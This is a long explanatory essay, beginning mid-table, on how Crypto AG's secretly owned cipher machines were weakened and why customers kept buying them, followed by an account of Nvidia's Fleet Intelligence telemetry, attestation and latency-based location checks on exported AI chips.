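| 4 | 0100 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 5 | 1001 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 6 | 0011 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The output is 100010011010111, which then repeats. Under such a rule, four cells can produce at most 15 digits before the sequence repeats, because they have 16 possible states and a register full of zeros stays that way.

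Suppose an embassy begins every telegram with the same greeting. An eavesdropper knows the message starts with 0110 and sees 1110 on the line. Adding the two gives 1000, which is the start of the output and also the whole key. With a copy of the machine, the eavesdropper can produce every later digit and read the rest of the telegram.

Hiding the wiring would not help much. An eavesdropper with the eight output digits 10001001 can work out both the key and which cells the circuit adds together. The register held 1000 when the circuit produced the fifth digit, a 1, so the leftmost cell must be part of the sum. It held 0001 before the sixth digit, a 0, so the rightmost cell is not. The seventh digit rules out the third cell in the same way, and the eighth shows that the second cell is part of the sum.

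The method also works for longer registers. A register with 100 cells can produce about 1.3 × 10^30 digits before it repeats, but 200 known digits, or 40 characters in the five-digit code that teleprinters used, are enough to work out the rest.

Real designs combine several registers or use feedback rules more complicated than addition, so that a codebreaker can't simply solve a few equations. It is not entirely clear how Jenks weakened his version. The Daily Herald describes output that seemed endless but repeated at intervals short enough for the NSA's computers to exploit. Crypto Museum describes a different fault, a sequence that was more or less predictable, and is still looking for a detailed description of the algorithm.

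Evidence that the H-460 was breakable comes from Cuba as well as the CIA. In 1988 a Cuban officer sent an analysis of the machine to the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, and the Cubans also shared their decryption software. Crypto Museum thinks Cuba had probably been able to read at least some H-460 traffic since 1984. Anyone who works out how to attack a weakened algorithm can exploit it, including the enemies of whoever weakened it.

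### The key that counts

Users of the H-460 entered a basic key of 25 letters and a message key of five. The basic key alone has 26^25 possible values, about 2.4 × 10^35, or roughly 2^117. A salesman could truthfully quote that number, but it indicates only how long trying every key would take. A cipher's *effective* key length is based on the work required by the best available attack.

A computer testing a billion keys a second would need about 4 × 10^13 years to try 2^100 keys. If a flaw reduces the key's effective length to 40 binary digits, the search takes 18 minutes, as in the earlier example. The user still enters the full key, and changing any part of it still changes the output.

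A smaller reduction can be enough. The Daily Herald reported that the rigging sometimes cut a codebreaking job from months to seconds. Going from three months to eight seconds, for example, is a speedup of about a million times, equivalent to shortening the key by 20 bits.

A designer could also leave the cipher strong enough to keep poorer codebreakers out. An effective length of 60 digits would occupy a computer of that speed for 37 years, but a thousand of them would finish in under two weeks. Computers in the 1970s were far slower, so the agencies needed enough computing power to exploit the weaknesses they had planted. The NSA needed special machines to break shift registers and had Cray supercomputers. The ZfCh, West Germany's cipher authority, had no Cray until 1985, and a former officer told Crypto Museum that it managed with very efficient programs instead. When customers complained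 about the H-460, the NSA supplied an algorithm that it could still break, but with more effort.

### Passing the tests

A suspicious customer could examine the machine's output for signs that it was not random. The usual tests count how often each digit or group of digits appears, or look for long runs and repetitions. The four-cell register does well on these tests. Its period contains eight 1s and seven 0s, and every group of four digits except 0000 occurs exactly once if the sequence is read as a loop. A longer register of the same kind would produce millions of well-balanced digits, but anyone who knew the wiring and a short stretch of output could predict the rest.

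The digits of π also pass the common tests for randomness, but someone who recognises them can look up the next one. A test can only find the kinds of pattern that the tester thought to look for. A test for simple feedback rules would expose the four-cell register immediately, so the designer of a rigged machine has to know which tests a customer is likely to run and make sure the output passes them.

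According to the BND history, after the agencies recruited the mathematician Kjell-Ove Widman in 1979, they adopted the principle that a rigged algorithm had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if someone found the weakness, "easily masked as implementation or human errors", as quoted in the Daily Herald. This wording comes only from the BND's account, but the algorithm that Widman introduced in 1981 fits it. According to Crypto Museum, that algorithm withstood an advanced attack using known text, yet the agencies could read its messages as easily as those encrypted with its predecessor.

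In the 1990s, former employees accused Crypto AG of rigging equipment. The Swiss federal police investigated, but even they found no proof, according to Crypto Museum.

### Who supplied the algorithms

Crypto AG's own engineers built most of the machines, but other people often decided how they scrambled messages. This is the record for some of the main products, mostly from the leaked histories as Crypto Museum reports them:

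| Machine | Source of the algorithm | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CX-52M | Jenks at the NSA | Long period, predictable to the NSA |
| H-460, and its teleprinter version, the T-450 | Jenks | The NSA later supplied stronger algorithms that it could still read |
| MCC-314, for bulk traffic | ZfCh | Company engineers repaired it for customers |
| CSE-280, for speech | ZfCh | The head of research secured it for Syria |
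| HC-500 series | Jenks | The NSA replaced the algorithm in 1979 and Widman replaced it in 1981 |
| HC-740, for data | Mengia Caflisch at Crypto AG | Fifty secure machines, then an NSA version |

Sources outside the leaked files support some of this. Jürg Spörndli, an engineer at the company for 16 years, said that NSA specialists visited often and that his manager told him several times to replace his own algorithm with a weaker one from elsewhere. A former employee told *Der Spiegel* in 1996 that the NSA's Nora Mackebee had insisted on certain algorithms. Crypto Museum believes the employee was Peter Frutiger, the former head of research, speaking under a false name. Frutiger attended the 1975 Motorola meeting whose minutes list Mackebee, so he was in a good position to know.

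The evidence that customers received different versions is also fairly good. The Daily Herald reports that the company always made at least two, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else, which agrees with the Swiss parliamentary inquiry. From 1977 each country with an H-460 had its own variant, marked by an extra digit in the model number. Crypto Museum owns an H-4605 whose algorithm is on a hand-wired board, with tangled copper wires that are very hard to trace. Separate variants had the legitimate purpose of stopping neighbouring countries from reading each other's messages, but they also made one country's inspection less useful to another.

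### The engineers who found the flaws

Crypto AG needed good engineers to build its machines, but they kept noticing that the algorithms were weak. Frutiger repaired the algorithms when customers complained. In 1974 he fixed the MCC-314 after Austria and Yugoslavia had found a weakness. He made several trips to Damascus, and in late 1976 the NSA discovered that he had also improved the Syrian army's CSE-280, which left the agency unable to read Syria's traffic.

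Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, fired Frutiger in March 1977. This angered the CIA and NSA, which thought a resentful former employee was more dangerous than a difficult current one. The NSA tried to find him another job without his knowledge. Frutiger himself said in 2020 that he had left because he could no longer take part in the rigging in good conscience.

His departure did not solve the problem. In November 1978 the Yugoslavs showed two company employees how they could break the MCC-314. The next month NSA specialists flew to Frankfurt with a suitable replacement algorithm, but learned that the company's engineers had already given the customer one of their own. At about the same time, Spörndli made the T-450 completely unreadable while working on a complaint from Egypt. The NSA insisted on its own version, and the company delivered that to the Egyptians.

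In February 1979 Spörndli found that he could break the HC-500 series with just 100 characters of known text. The company had already sold more than 1,700 of these machines. He and his colleague Mengia Caflisch could follow the algorithm step by step, which customers examining the output could not do. "The algorithms always looked fishy," Spörndli told reporters. At the NSA, Dave Frasier designed a repair that defeated this attack and kept the machines readable. For the portable model, a technician had to remove three memory chips and solder in new ones.

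Wagner had hired Caflisch in 1978 even though NSA officials warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". Crypto Museum says she soon broke the repaired HC-500 algorithm as well. Caflisch recalled that "not all questions appeared to be welcome". She also designed an algorithm for the HC-740 that the NSA could not read, and the company built 50 machines with it before managers stopped production. The company put a rigged algorithm in the rest and sold the secure machines to banks, keeping them away from foreign governments.

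Wagner eventually told a few of the researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". The Daily Herald reports that this quietened them, because they took it to mean that the German government was imposing restrictions. This half-truth explained the bad algorithms without revealing that the CIA and BND owned the company.

Widman was a more lasting solution. He met NSA and ZfCh specialists every six weeks, worked out new algorithms with them and brought the plans back to the engineers. His reputation made him hard to contradict. He also reworked secure algorithms that his colleagues had designed before he arrived, and he found explaining these changes to them the hardest part of the job.

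### Nothing extra to send

In 1998 the journalist Wayne Madsen wrote that Crypto AG's machines sent the secret key along with each message. Crypto Museum says this was true of only one model, the CSE-280, which hid the key in a signal it already had to send at the start of a call to synchronise the two ends. The other machines didn't need to send the key, because the agencies could recover the text from the enciphered message by computation.

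A customer watching the line would therefore have seen only its own messages going to their intended recipients. The agencies had only that ordinary radio and cable traffic to work with, so they learned nothing from machines that weren't used. Two years after Nigeria bought a large shipment, the agencies had learned nothing from it, and the company sent a representative to find out why. According to the German history quoted in the Daily Herald, he found the machines in a warehouse, still in their original packaging.

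## Who suspected Crypto AG, and what did its customers do?

Governments were complaining about weak Crypto AG machines by the mid-1970s, and newspapers had published the main accusations by the end of 1995. Many customers kept buying throughout. Nearly everything known about their reasons comes from the agencies that were deceiving them, so the evidence is more reliable on what customers told the company than on what they thought in private.

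### Complaints from customers

The earliest public warning came in September 1960, when two NSA employees, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, defected to the Soviet Union and announced in Moscow that the United States was deciphering its own allies' secret messages. Dover and Aldrich report that Martin named some of the targets, including Italy, Turkey, Yugoslavia, Indonesia and Uruguay. Those governments had now been warned that their messages were being read, but the defectors did not mention Crypto AG and apparently didn't connect the codebreaking to Boris Hagelin's machines.

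The customers who complained in the 1970s had studied the equipment themselves. By 1976 Italy and Egypt had found the weakness in the H-460. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, reassured them and took the machines back to install the NSA's replacement algorithm. The Italian army had already returned its first 82 H-460s because they worked so badly. Yet in 1981, according to the Daily Herald, Italy was one of the company's three biggest customers, along with Saudi Arabia and Iran.

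In June 1979, a few months after a Crypto AG engineer found the flaw in the HC-500 series, the Argentine navy discovered it too and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. The military junta was then murdering prisoners by throwing them out of aircraft over the sea, and Crypto Museum says Wagner feared the same treatment. He immediately offered the repair that the NSA had just designed, and the navy accepted it. But the Argentines mainly wanted help reading their neighbours' messages, and a promise that the company would not tell those neighbours about the weakness.

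Chile complained too, and threatened to buy from Datotek, an American competitor. Kjell-Ove Widman, the mathematician the agencies had placed inside the company, replied that Datotek would never get an export licence. He could say this because he knew the NSA would back him up. He also promised the Chileans a stronger algorithm that nobody else would have, and Chile remained a customer.

Widman often began by agreeing with other customers that the algorithm was poor. He told them, correctly, that it dated from before his time, and falsely promised to fix it.

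### The Falklands War and *The Puzzle Palace*

On 3 April 1982, the day after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, Ted Rowlands, a former Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that Britain had been reading Argentine telegrams for years, but he didn't say how. After losing the war, the Argentines concluded that their Crypto AG equipment had exposed their messages and sent for Widman.

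He told them that the NSA had probably broken an old speech scrambler. The Argentines had used two such scramblers, one from Datotek and one from Crypto AG, both built on analogue technology that specialists knew was insecure. He insisted that the HC-500 machines were digital and unbreakable. After a long argument, the Argentines accepted this. "The bluff worked," the CIA's historian wrote, and Argentina kept buying.

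Accounts differ on who helped the British. According to the Daily Herald, the CIA history says the Reagan administration passed them intelligence from Argentina's Crypto AG machines. Crypto Museum says the NSA refused to help, and that the Dutch navy instead taught GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, to read both Datotek and Crypto AG systems. If Crypto Museum is right, the weakness was useful to a country that had no share in the company.

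The same year, the American journalist James Bamford published *The Puzzle Palace*, a history of the NSA. Two pages in the middle of the book described a secret arrangement with Crypto AG. Bamford had found evidence of it in William Friedman's papers at a library in Lexington, Virginia. The papers mentioned a "Boris project", and Friedman's biographer, Ronald Clark, had already noticed some odd trips to Europe in them. Bamford understood the deal only in part, and thought Hagelin had agreed to tell the NSA about design changes for particular customers.

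The NSA removed sensitive papers from the library. In Zug, a CIA officer posing as a historian spent several days going through Hagelin's files with his permission and sent the incriminating ones to Washington. Crypto AG dismissed the book as a rumour meant to deprive poorer countries of good Swiss machines. Dover and Aldrich find that the book made no difference to the operation.

### Reagan's speech

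In April 1986, President Reagan announced air strikes on Libya, which he blamed for bombing the La Belle discotheque. As evidence, he said that Libya's embassy in East Berlin had received orders a week before the attack and had reported its success to Tripoli the day after. Only someone who had read the messages could have known this. The next morning, the Washington Post ran a headline about intercepted and decoded Libyan cables.

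Reagan did not say who had made the Libyan machines, but Iran knew, because it used machines from the same company. Iranian officials questioned Crypto AG's salesman, Hans Bühler, at length that year, which makes it hard to believe Dover and Aldrich's claim that Iran failed to notice the hint. Whatever they suspected, the Iranians kept using the machines, and the NSA was still decrypting large numbers of their messages in 1988. The American, British and German agencies had expected Reagan's remarks to do far more damage.

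### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Bühler, 51, was one of the company's best salesmen. He flew to Tehran on 14 March 1992 and was due home six days later. At the end of the month the Swiss embassy reported that the Iranians had arrested him, along with the owner of Crypto AG's Iranian distributor, the owner's brother-in-law and an Iranian officer. They accused him of spying, bribery, illegal contacts and drinking alcohol. Bühler did not know that the machines were weak or that intelligence agencies owned his employer.

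The Daily Herald presents the arrest as Iran finally acting on its suspicions. But according to Crypto Museum, the Iranians never raised the subject of rigged equipment, and the CIA later concluded that they had probably seized Bühler to trade for an Iranian whom Switzerland had arrested over the murder of Shapour Bakhtiar, a former Iranian prime minister. The CIA history says Iran resumed buying from Crypto AG "almost immediately". This fits Crypto Museum's account better, because a government that thought the machines were leaking its secrets would probably have stopped ordering them.

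In September the Iranians set bail at $1 million, more than the company could raise. The BND offered to pay half. Crypto Museum and Dover and Aldrich both say the CIA was willing to pay the rest until the White House overruled it. The Daily Herald says the CIA itself refused because American policy forbade ransoms. The BND paid the whole sum, and Bühler landed in Zurich on 5 January 1993.

Bühler came back traumatised. He suspected that the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did, and he thought the company had done too little to free him. In March 1993, against the wishes of both agencies, Crypto AG fired him. He then contacted almost everyone in the firm, along with Peter Frutiger, the research chief whom Wagner had fired 16 years earlier. The company settled with Bühler for 250,000 francs, but on 23 March 1994 he said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind the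 company. At about the same time, the Swiss journalist Res Strehle published a book on the case.

Michael Grupe, who had succeeded Wagner as chief executive, went on Swiss television to deny accusations that he knew were true. The CIA's historian thought Grupe was credible and may have saved the operation.

### The newspapers and the cancellations

Bühler's story led Scott Shane of The Baltimore Sun to start calling former employees. On 10 December 1995 the newspaper reported that NSA officials had secretly visited Zug, and cited the 1975 minutes that named one of them.

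Crypto AG answered with a two-page statement. *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), a post on a mailing list about cryptography and privacy, quotes the company as calling the accusations "old hearsay" that repeated tales from 25 or more years earlier. The company also hinted that somebody had invented the rumours to harass it. The accusations could be old and still be true, but the company could point out that it had survived them before.

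This time at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. Dover and Aldrich date this to 1996 or earlier. Six is only about a tenth of the 62 countries identified as targets in the leaked documents. But Saudi Arabia, Italy and Indonesia had been three of the company's four biggest customers in 1981, so the business probably suffered much more than the number suggests. The fourth, Iran, stayed. None of the accounts separates cancellations from suspensions or records whether any customers came back.

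Publicity only partly explains the decline. The market had been shrinking since the late 1980s, as governments learned from the public debate about public-key cryptography, a method that lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. By 1996 a growing number of poorer countries were using their own ciphers.

Armin Huber, Grupe's successor, continued the denials in 2000. He said that outside interference was impossible because Crypto AG belonged to a holding company in Liechtenstein, but the CIA owned Crypto AG through that holding company.

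### From the archives to February 2020

After the NSA released Friedman's papers in 2014, governments could read that Hagelin had bargained with American intelligence in the 1950s. Dover and Aldrich say that most of the letters between Friedman and Hagelin were released in 2015 and that one is still secret. None of the main histories mentions a customer who reacted to the papers.

Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, wasn't deterred either. He bought Crypto AG's international business in 2018 and later told reporters he had considered the old allegations "just rumors". Foreign governments still had large contracts with the company, and he assumed they had tested its products thoroughly and would have left if they had found anything wrong. If customers reasoned the same way about each other, each may have been relying on checks that nobody had made.

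More than a dozen countries were still using the products when journalists revealed the CIA's ownership in February 2020, some only out of inertia. Linde, who said he felt betrayed, promised to check everything he sold for hidden weaknesses. But the Swiss government suspended his company's export licence, so we cannot tell how many customers would have left on their own. In July he was preparing to lay off 83 of his 85 employees.

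### Why so many stayed

Replacing cipher machines was expensive. Governments also had secure rooms in their embassies and clerks trained on the old equipment. Because both ends of a link need compatible machines, a foreign ministry could not easily change one embassy at a time. Former intelligence officials told the reporters that traffic kept coming after the 1990s because of inertia, especially from less developed countries. The expense and difficulty of switching are a good explanation for why customers left slowly, but not for why customers with a grievance, such as Argentina, placed new orders.

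Switzerland's reputation helped sell the machines because buyers associated the country with neutrality and good engineering. That reputation must have been less reassuring after 1994, when Bühler, a former salesman, was accusing the company on Swiss television. To keep trusting the machines, a customer had to believe Grupe over Bühler, though neither man had shown the public any proof.

Widman's technical explanations clearly mattered, but they did not always work on the customers one would expect. The Argentines had found a real flaw, but he still persuaded them. The Egyptians kept complaining in the 1980s about features that had nothing to do with security, so he could tell they were guessing, yet they eventually decided to buy from an Austrian company, Mils Electronic.

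Many buyers may have worried less about American spying than about spying by their neighbours. Dover and Aldrich suggest that Argentina probably knew the Americans might be reading its messages and minded this less than it would have minded Chile reading them. They say the same of Pakistan and India. The Argentine navy's behaviour in 1979 is good evidence for this view, because it asked for help against its neighbours as soon as it found the flaw. But Argentina kept buying even after a war in which its messages had reached the British, which should have changed its calculation. Egypt worried about the Americans from early on and set university mathematicians to work on its own ciphers in 1975, but remained a customer for many years.

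Some officials had personal reasons to be satisfied with Crypto AG. According to the BND history, a company executive travelled to Riyadh with ten Rolex watches in his luggage. The company later arranged training in Switzerland for Saudi customers and paid for their visits to brothels. The Daily Herald reports that the firm bribed government officials to help protect its market. An official who accepted such benefits had little to gain from reporting a weak algorithm, and doing so might have forced him to explain why he had recommended the machine.

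Dover and Aldrich also mention American pressure on countries to keep the machines, but give no example, so it is hard to say how much the pressure contributed.

### Where else could a customer go?

A customer who decided to leave had to find a supplier that Western intelligence had not already reached. The BND's policy, according to its own sources, was to approach any company that wanted to make or sell cipher equipment. Companies that agreed to make readable machines got help with algorithms and export licences. Crypto Museum has compiled an incomplete list from unreleased CIA and BND documents. It shows three companies that the agencies owned, 14 that they controlled to some degree, and only two outside their control. These are some of the suppliers a buyer might have considered:

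| Supplier | Country | Relationship with the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Datotek | United States | Under their control |
| Mils Electronic | Austria | Under BND control from the late 1970s, and later the CIA's |
| TST Timmann | West Germany | A BND engineer inside the firm wrote its algorithms for several years |
| Philips | Netherlands | Helped make a readable machine for Turkey |
| Omnisec | Switzerland | CIA-owned |
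| Gretag | Switzerland | Refused to cooperate |
| RanData | Australia | Outside their control |

The word "control" is used broadly here. Most of Mils's machines used unbreakable random key tape, so Egypt may have benefited from choosing Mils. Chile would probably have gained little from choosing Datotek.

Turkey was more suspicious than most buyers but still ended up with a machine whose messages foreign intelligence could read. In the early 1980s it wanted to replace a tape system that its clerks used incorrectly. It hoped to divert to its diplomats some Aroflex machines, which Philips and Siemens had developed for NATO. NATO's rules did not allow this, so the sellers offered a civilian Siemens model called the T-1000/CA. Turkey turned it down, probably because it thought the model was insecure. The NSA, Dutch intelligence and Philips then built Turkey a modified T-1000/CA that looked like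 a genuine Aroflex.

Gretag was the safest of the established suppliers for most of the Cold War. Its founder, Edgar Gretener, lost his temper whenever the Americans approached him. After he died in 1958, the chemical company Ciba-Geigy took over the firm and repeatedly refused to sell it to the NSA and CIA because it was profitable. A BND officer wrote in 2011 that Gretag had been the biggest danger to the operation. He said that Libya bought Gretag's equipment, without giving a date, and that other countries threatened to do the same. Crypto AG responded by cutting its prices, and the agencies smeared Gretag.

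By the 1990s Gretag was no longer a safe alternative. According to Crypto Museum, the American telephone company AT&T bought it in 1991 at the CIA's urging. The Americans wanted its devices for protecting messages between banks on the SWIFT network. Gretag had just sold that part of its business to a new Swiss company, Omnisec, without knowing that the CIA owned Omnisec too. In 1995 a company founded by two former NSA employees took over Gretag, which went into liquidation in 2004.

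A country that left Crypto AG because of the Baltimore Sun's report and wanted another Swiss supplier would therefore have found Omnisec, which belonged to the CIA, and what remained of Gretag under its new American owner. The founders' past does not prove that they weakened anything. The evidence against Omnisec is stronger, because the Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed that it had sold insecure devices. The date of the CIA's involvement is less certain. The Daily Herald reports that the CIA secretly acquired a second cipher company, which it does not name, only after the BND left the partnership. Either that was a different company or one of the dates is wrong.

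In 1987 the CIA learned by accident that Australian intelligence did not control RanData, and ordered Wagner to cancel the joint venture he was about to form with the company. Foreign buyers could not obtain the list the CIA was using, so they could not have known that RanData was one of the few suppliers worth trying.

### The states that never bought

The Soviet Union and China were never customers. The Daily Herald and Dover and Aldrich both attribute this to a correct suspicion that the company had ties to the West, but say little about what prompted it. The Soviet Union had some obvious grounds for suspicion, since Hagelin had equipped the American army in World War II, and after 1960 Martin and Mitchell were in Moscow and could explain what American codebreakers were able to do.

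Both countries could also act on their suspicions because they already had good ciphers of their own. In 1948, four years before Crypto AG opened in Zug, the Soviet Union replaced all its systems and supplied new ones to North Korea. The CIA history describes Soviet, Chinese and North Korean systems of the early 1950s as almost impenetrable. These governments could refuse a Swiss machine and keep using what they had, whereas Argentina or Egypt would have had to find another foreign supplier or train enough mathematicians to do without one.

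Iraq shows that a customer could eventually switch to domestic machines. It was among Crypto AG's largest customers in 1981, but by the end of the decade Saddam Hussein was insisting on domestic production and the company had lost most of its Iraqi market. The sources do not cover whether he suspected the machines or how good the Iraqi replacements were.

Several former Soviet allies, by contrast, were willing to buy from Crypto AG, which belonged to the CIA, because they distrusted Moscow. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they no longer wanted Soviet cipher machines, and Crypto Museum reports that Crypto AG saw them as promising new customers. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Romania appear in the leaked documents as targets.

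The Crypto AG case therefore gives limited support to the idea that exposure drives buyers away. Suspicion without proof often changed nothing, and even a customer that had found a real flaw might let Crypto AG repair it. The Soviet Union and China, the two strongest rivals of the United States, did not need the company's machines and avoided them from the beginning. But other governments used the machines to report on their dealings with Moscow and Beijing, and the CIA history suggests that American intelligence learned a great deal from those messages.

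## What does monitoring in an exported AI chip report, and to whom?

Unlike Crypto AG's customers, a foreign buyer of Nvidia's chips can learn quite a lot about what the monitoring system, Fleet Intelligence, sends, because Nvidia publishes its manuals and some of its code. The buyer will find it harder to learn what the chip's firmware and circuits do underneath that software, or how much reporting the American government will eventually demand.

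### What the software collects

Customers install a small program, which Nvidia calls an *agent*, that runs in the background on their GPU servers. They see its readings by logging in to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia offered the service free to the owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs when it announced general availability.

According to the notes that accompany the source code (Nvidia, 2026), the agent reads temperature, power draw, the GPUs' clock speeds and error codes, and the server's processor, memory, disk and network use. A separate inventory record gives the driver and operating system versions and, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, the GPUs' serial numbers. Nvidia says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, which should exclude the customer's prompts, training data and models.

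According to Nvidia's *Configuration*, the agent on each server by default sends health data every minute and an inventory every hour, and has the GPUs' identity checked once a day. The health data contain none of the customer's work but could still reveal something about it. If 10,000 GPUs went from idle to nearly full power one afternoon and stayed there for two months, anyone with the data could reasonably guess that the customer was training a large model.

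The customer decides which of its staff can log in. A cloud company can also set up alerts on machines that its tenants are using. An early manual, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, says the service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. Nvidia's announcement says the company will also use some of the data to predict failures, with the service continuously gathering anonymous signals about faults from all customers.

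BIS, the American export-control office, has no login. Under the documented process, the customer downloads a report and gives it to BIS. But the readings are already on an American company's servers, and a later section covers what American law could compel that company to do with them.

### What the signatures prove

The temperature readings pass through software on the customer's server, so a dishonest customer could fake them. *Attestation* is harder to fake. It is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. Nvidia's announcement describes a check in four steps:

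1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and settings, known as evidence.
2. The GPU signs the evidence with credentials stored on the chip.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service compares the measurements with values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

This kind of measurement is usually a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a much longer file. Changing a single digit of the firmware changes the fingerprint completely. The signature depends on a secret key that should never leave the chip, so another computer can't produce the chip's signature.

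Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* explains that customers can also make the comparison on their own machines with a local verifier. The correct values still come from Nvidia. A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and is running firmware that Nvidia approved, but not that the firmware is harmless. A Crypto AG H-460 straight from the factory would have passed a similar check, because the manufacturer intended its algorithm to be weak.

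At launch, Nvidia supported attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The service also monitors older Hopper chips, but without this signed proof of identity.

By August 2026 Nvidia had added a second kind of signature, on the inventory reports that customers download. Nvidia's *Reports* recommends these reports for audits and regulatory compliance. Anyone can check the signature with a free tool. A valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the report and that nobody has changed it since, so an auditor does not have to trust the customer not to alter it.

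The auditor still has to ask where the information in the report came from, especially the server's location. Fleet Intelligence groups servers into "compute zones", which might be data centres, states or countries. Nvidia's *Inventory* says that the agent on the customer's server supplies the zone's name, and Nvidia's *Usage* shows that whoever enrols the server can type it in. An operator in Shanghai could presumably type "Kuala Lumpur". Nvidia's signature on a report for that zone would then certify only that its service had received the name. Nvidia may compare the name with other evidence, such as the server's internet address, but its enrolment instructions don't mention this.

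### Finding a chip by the delay

*Location verification* means checking where a chip is without relying on the owner's word. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. It had demonstrated the feature privately but not yet released it, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The method measures how long messages take to travel to and from Nvidia's servers, and The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes it as about as accurate as other internet location services. Nvidia's release notes up to version 1.6 list no such feature, so it is unclear whether the software that neoclouds must now install will use it.

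Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a question to a chip and receives the answer 10 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip can be no more than 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. Each extra millisecond of round-trip time raises that limit by 100 km.

If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore answers a server there within 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 km of that server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Its owner could install a decoy computer in Singapore to answer quickly, but the server can defeat this by including a new random number in each question and requiring the chip to sign it, because the decoy would have to forward the number to Shanghai and wait for the signature.

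A slow reply is much less informative. If the reply takes 50 milliseconds, the chip could be 5,000 km away, or it could be in the next building if the message took an indirect route or the chip spent 49 milliseconds on the signature. An honest customer may therefore fail the test because of a bad connection. Since an owner can add delay but not remove it, a smuggler can pass only by keeping the chip nearby, extracting its secret key or defeating the timing software.

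The location is also imprecise. A 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi shows only that the chip is within 200 km, an area that includes part of southern China. Servers in other places would narrow the area if the replies were fast enough. A cautious inspector should also allow for radio or laser signals, which travel through air or space at nearly 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a 10-millisecond reply could come from 1,500 km away.

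### From an option to a condition

In December 2025 Nvidia described the service as opt-in and said its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that optional software might do little to stop smugglers, who could leave it off. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

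The announcement of 30 November 2026 made this option a requirement for neoclouds outside the United States, to support BIS audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Nvidia's press release, as reported in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is a small share of the market, since a single leading AI developer may train on that many. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are where they should be.

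It is unclear exactly who must comply. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the requirement applies to "some" overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI, while most other reports mention no exceptions. TechRadar reports that Nvidia has also not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose.

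The software is unlikely to locate a smuggled chip directly, because the smuggler would not enrol it, but it could show that a chip had gone missing. If a neocloud in Malaysia enrols 8,000 GPUs and resells 1,000 of them, those 1,000 stop reporting, and the inventory keeps the time of each server's last report to Nvidia's service. An auditor can then ask to see the missing GPUs. This only works if the neocloud enrols everything it buys, which Nvidia could check by comparing the enrolled serial numbers with its sales records.

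In the same announcement, Nvidia created the post of vice-president for global intelligence and national security. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks* reports that this executive will lead a team with government experience that will deal with the intelligence and national security community and assess the risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers. Earlier in November, Nvidia had set up a board committee to oversee national security and export controls.

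None of this shows that the new team or intelligence agencies will see telemetry from Fleet Intelligence. An American chipmaker has an ordinary reason to talk to the agencies, because they may know who is buying its products through intermediaries. But a foreign customer can't see what the team and the agencies tell each other, and it now knows that assessing customers is part of the team's job.

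### Where the chip is and who is using it

Location verification cannot detect a Chinese company that rents a chip legally installed in Malaysia and uses it over the internet. The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to stop this, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that BIS acted anyway in November, and that Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand as a result. The Business Times describes the measure as a move to limit Chinese companies' cloud access to advanced AI chips and servers.

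Nvidia says it will apply the new rules worldwide, and it supports legislation that would give them explicit authority. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has also warned neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49 percent of their business. That limit concerns who the customers are, so an auditor cannot check compliance by measuring a GPU's temperature or position.

Fleet Intelligence is badly suited to enforcing limits on remote access, because its published list of components covers the machine and its system software but not the identity of the person renting the machine. Officials would need the neocloud's customer records, or a way to connect a particular computation to the company that ordered it. Either would be more intrusive than anything Nvidia has announced. A government that accepts location checks today might reasonably worry that such a requirement will come next.

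### Should the law require it?

Nvidia could drop its own requirement at any time, but the Chip Security Act would put location verification into American law. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. Licensed exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The bill did not specify a technical method, so software might be enough.

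That version told the Commerce Department to study whether chips should have further security mechanisms, but it did not order chipmakers to install a kill switch. Representative Bill Foster, who helped introduce the House version, said in 2025 that he was planning a stronger bill, which would make regulators write rules to stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed. In early December 2026, Tom's Hardware still described tracking devices in GPU hardware as a proposal by lawmakers.

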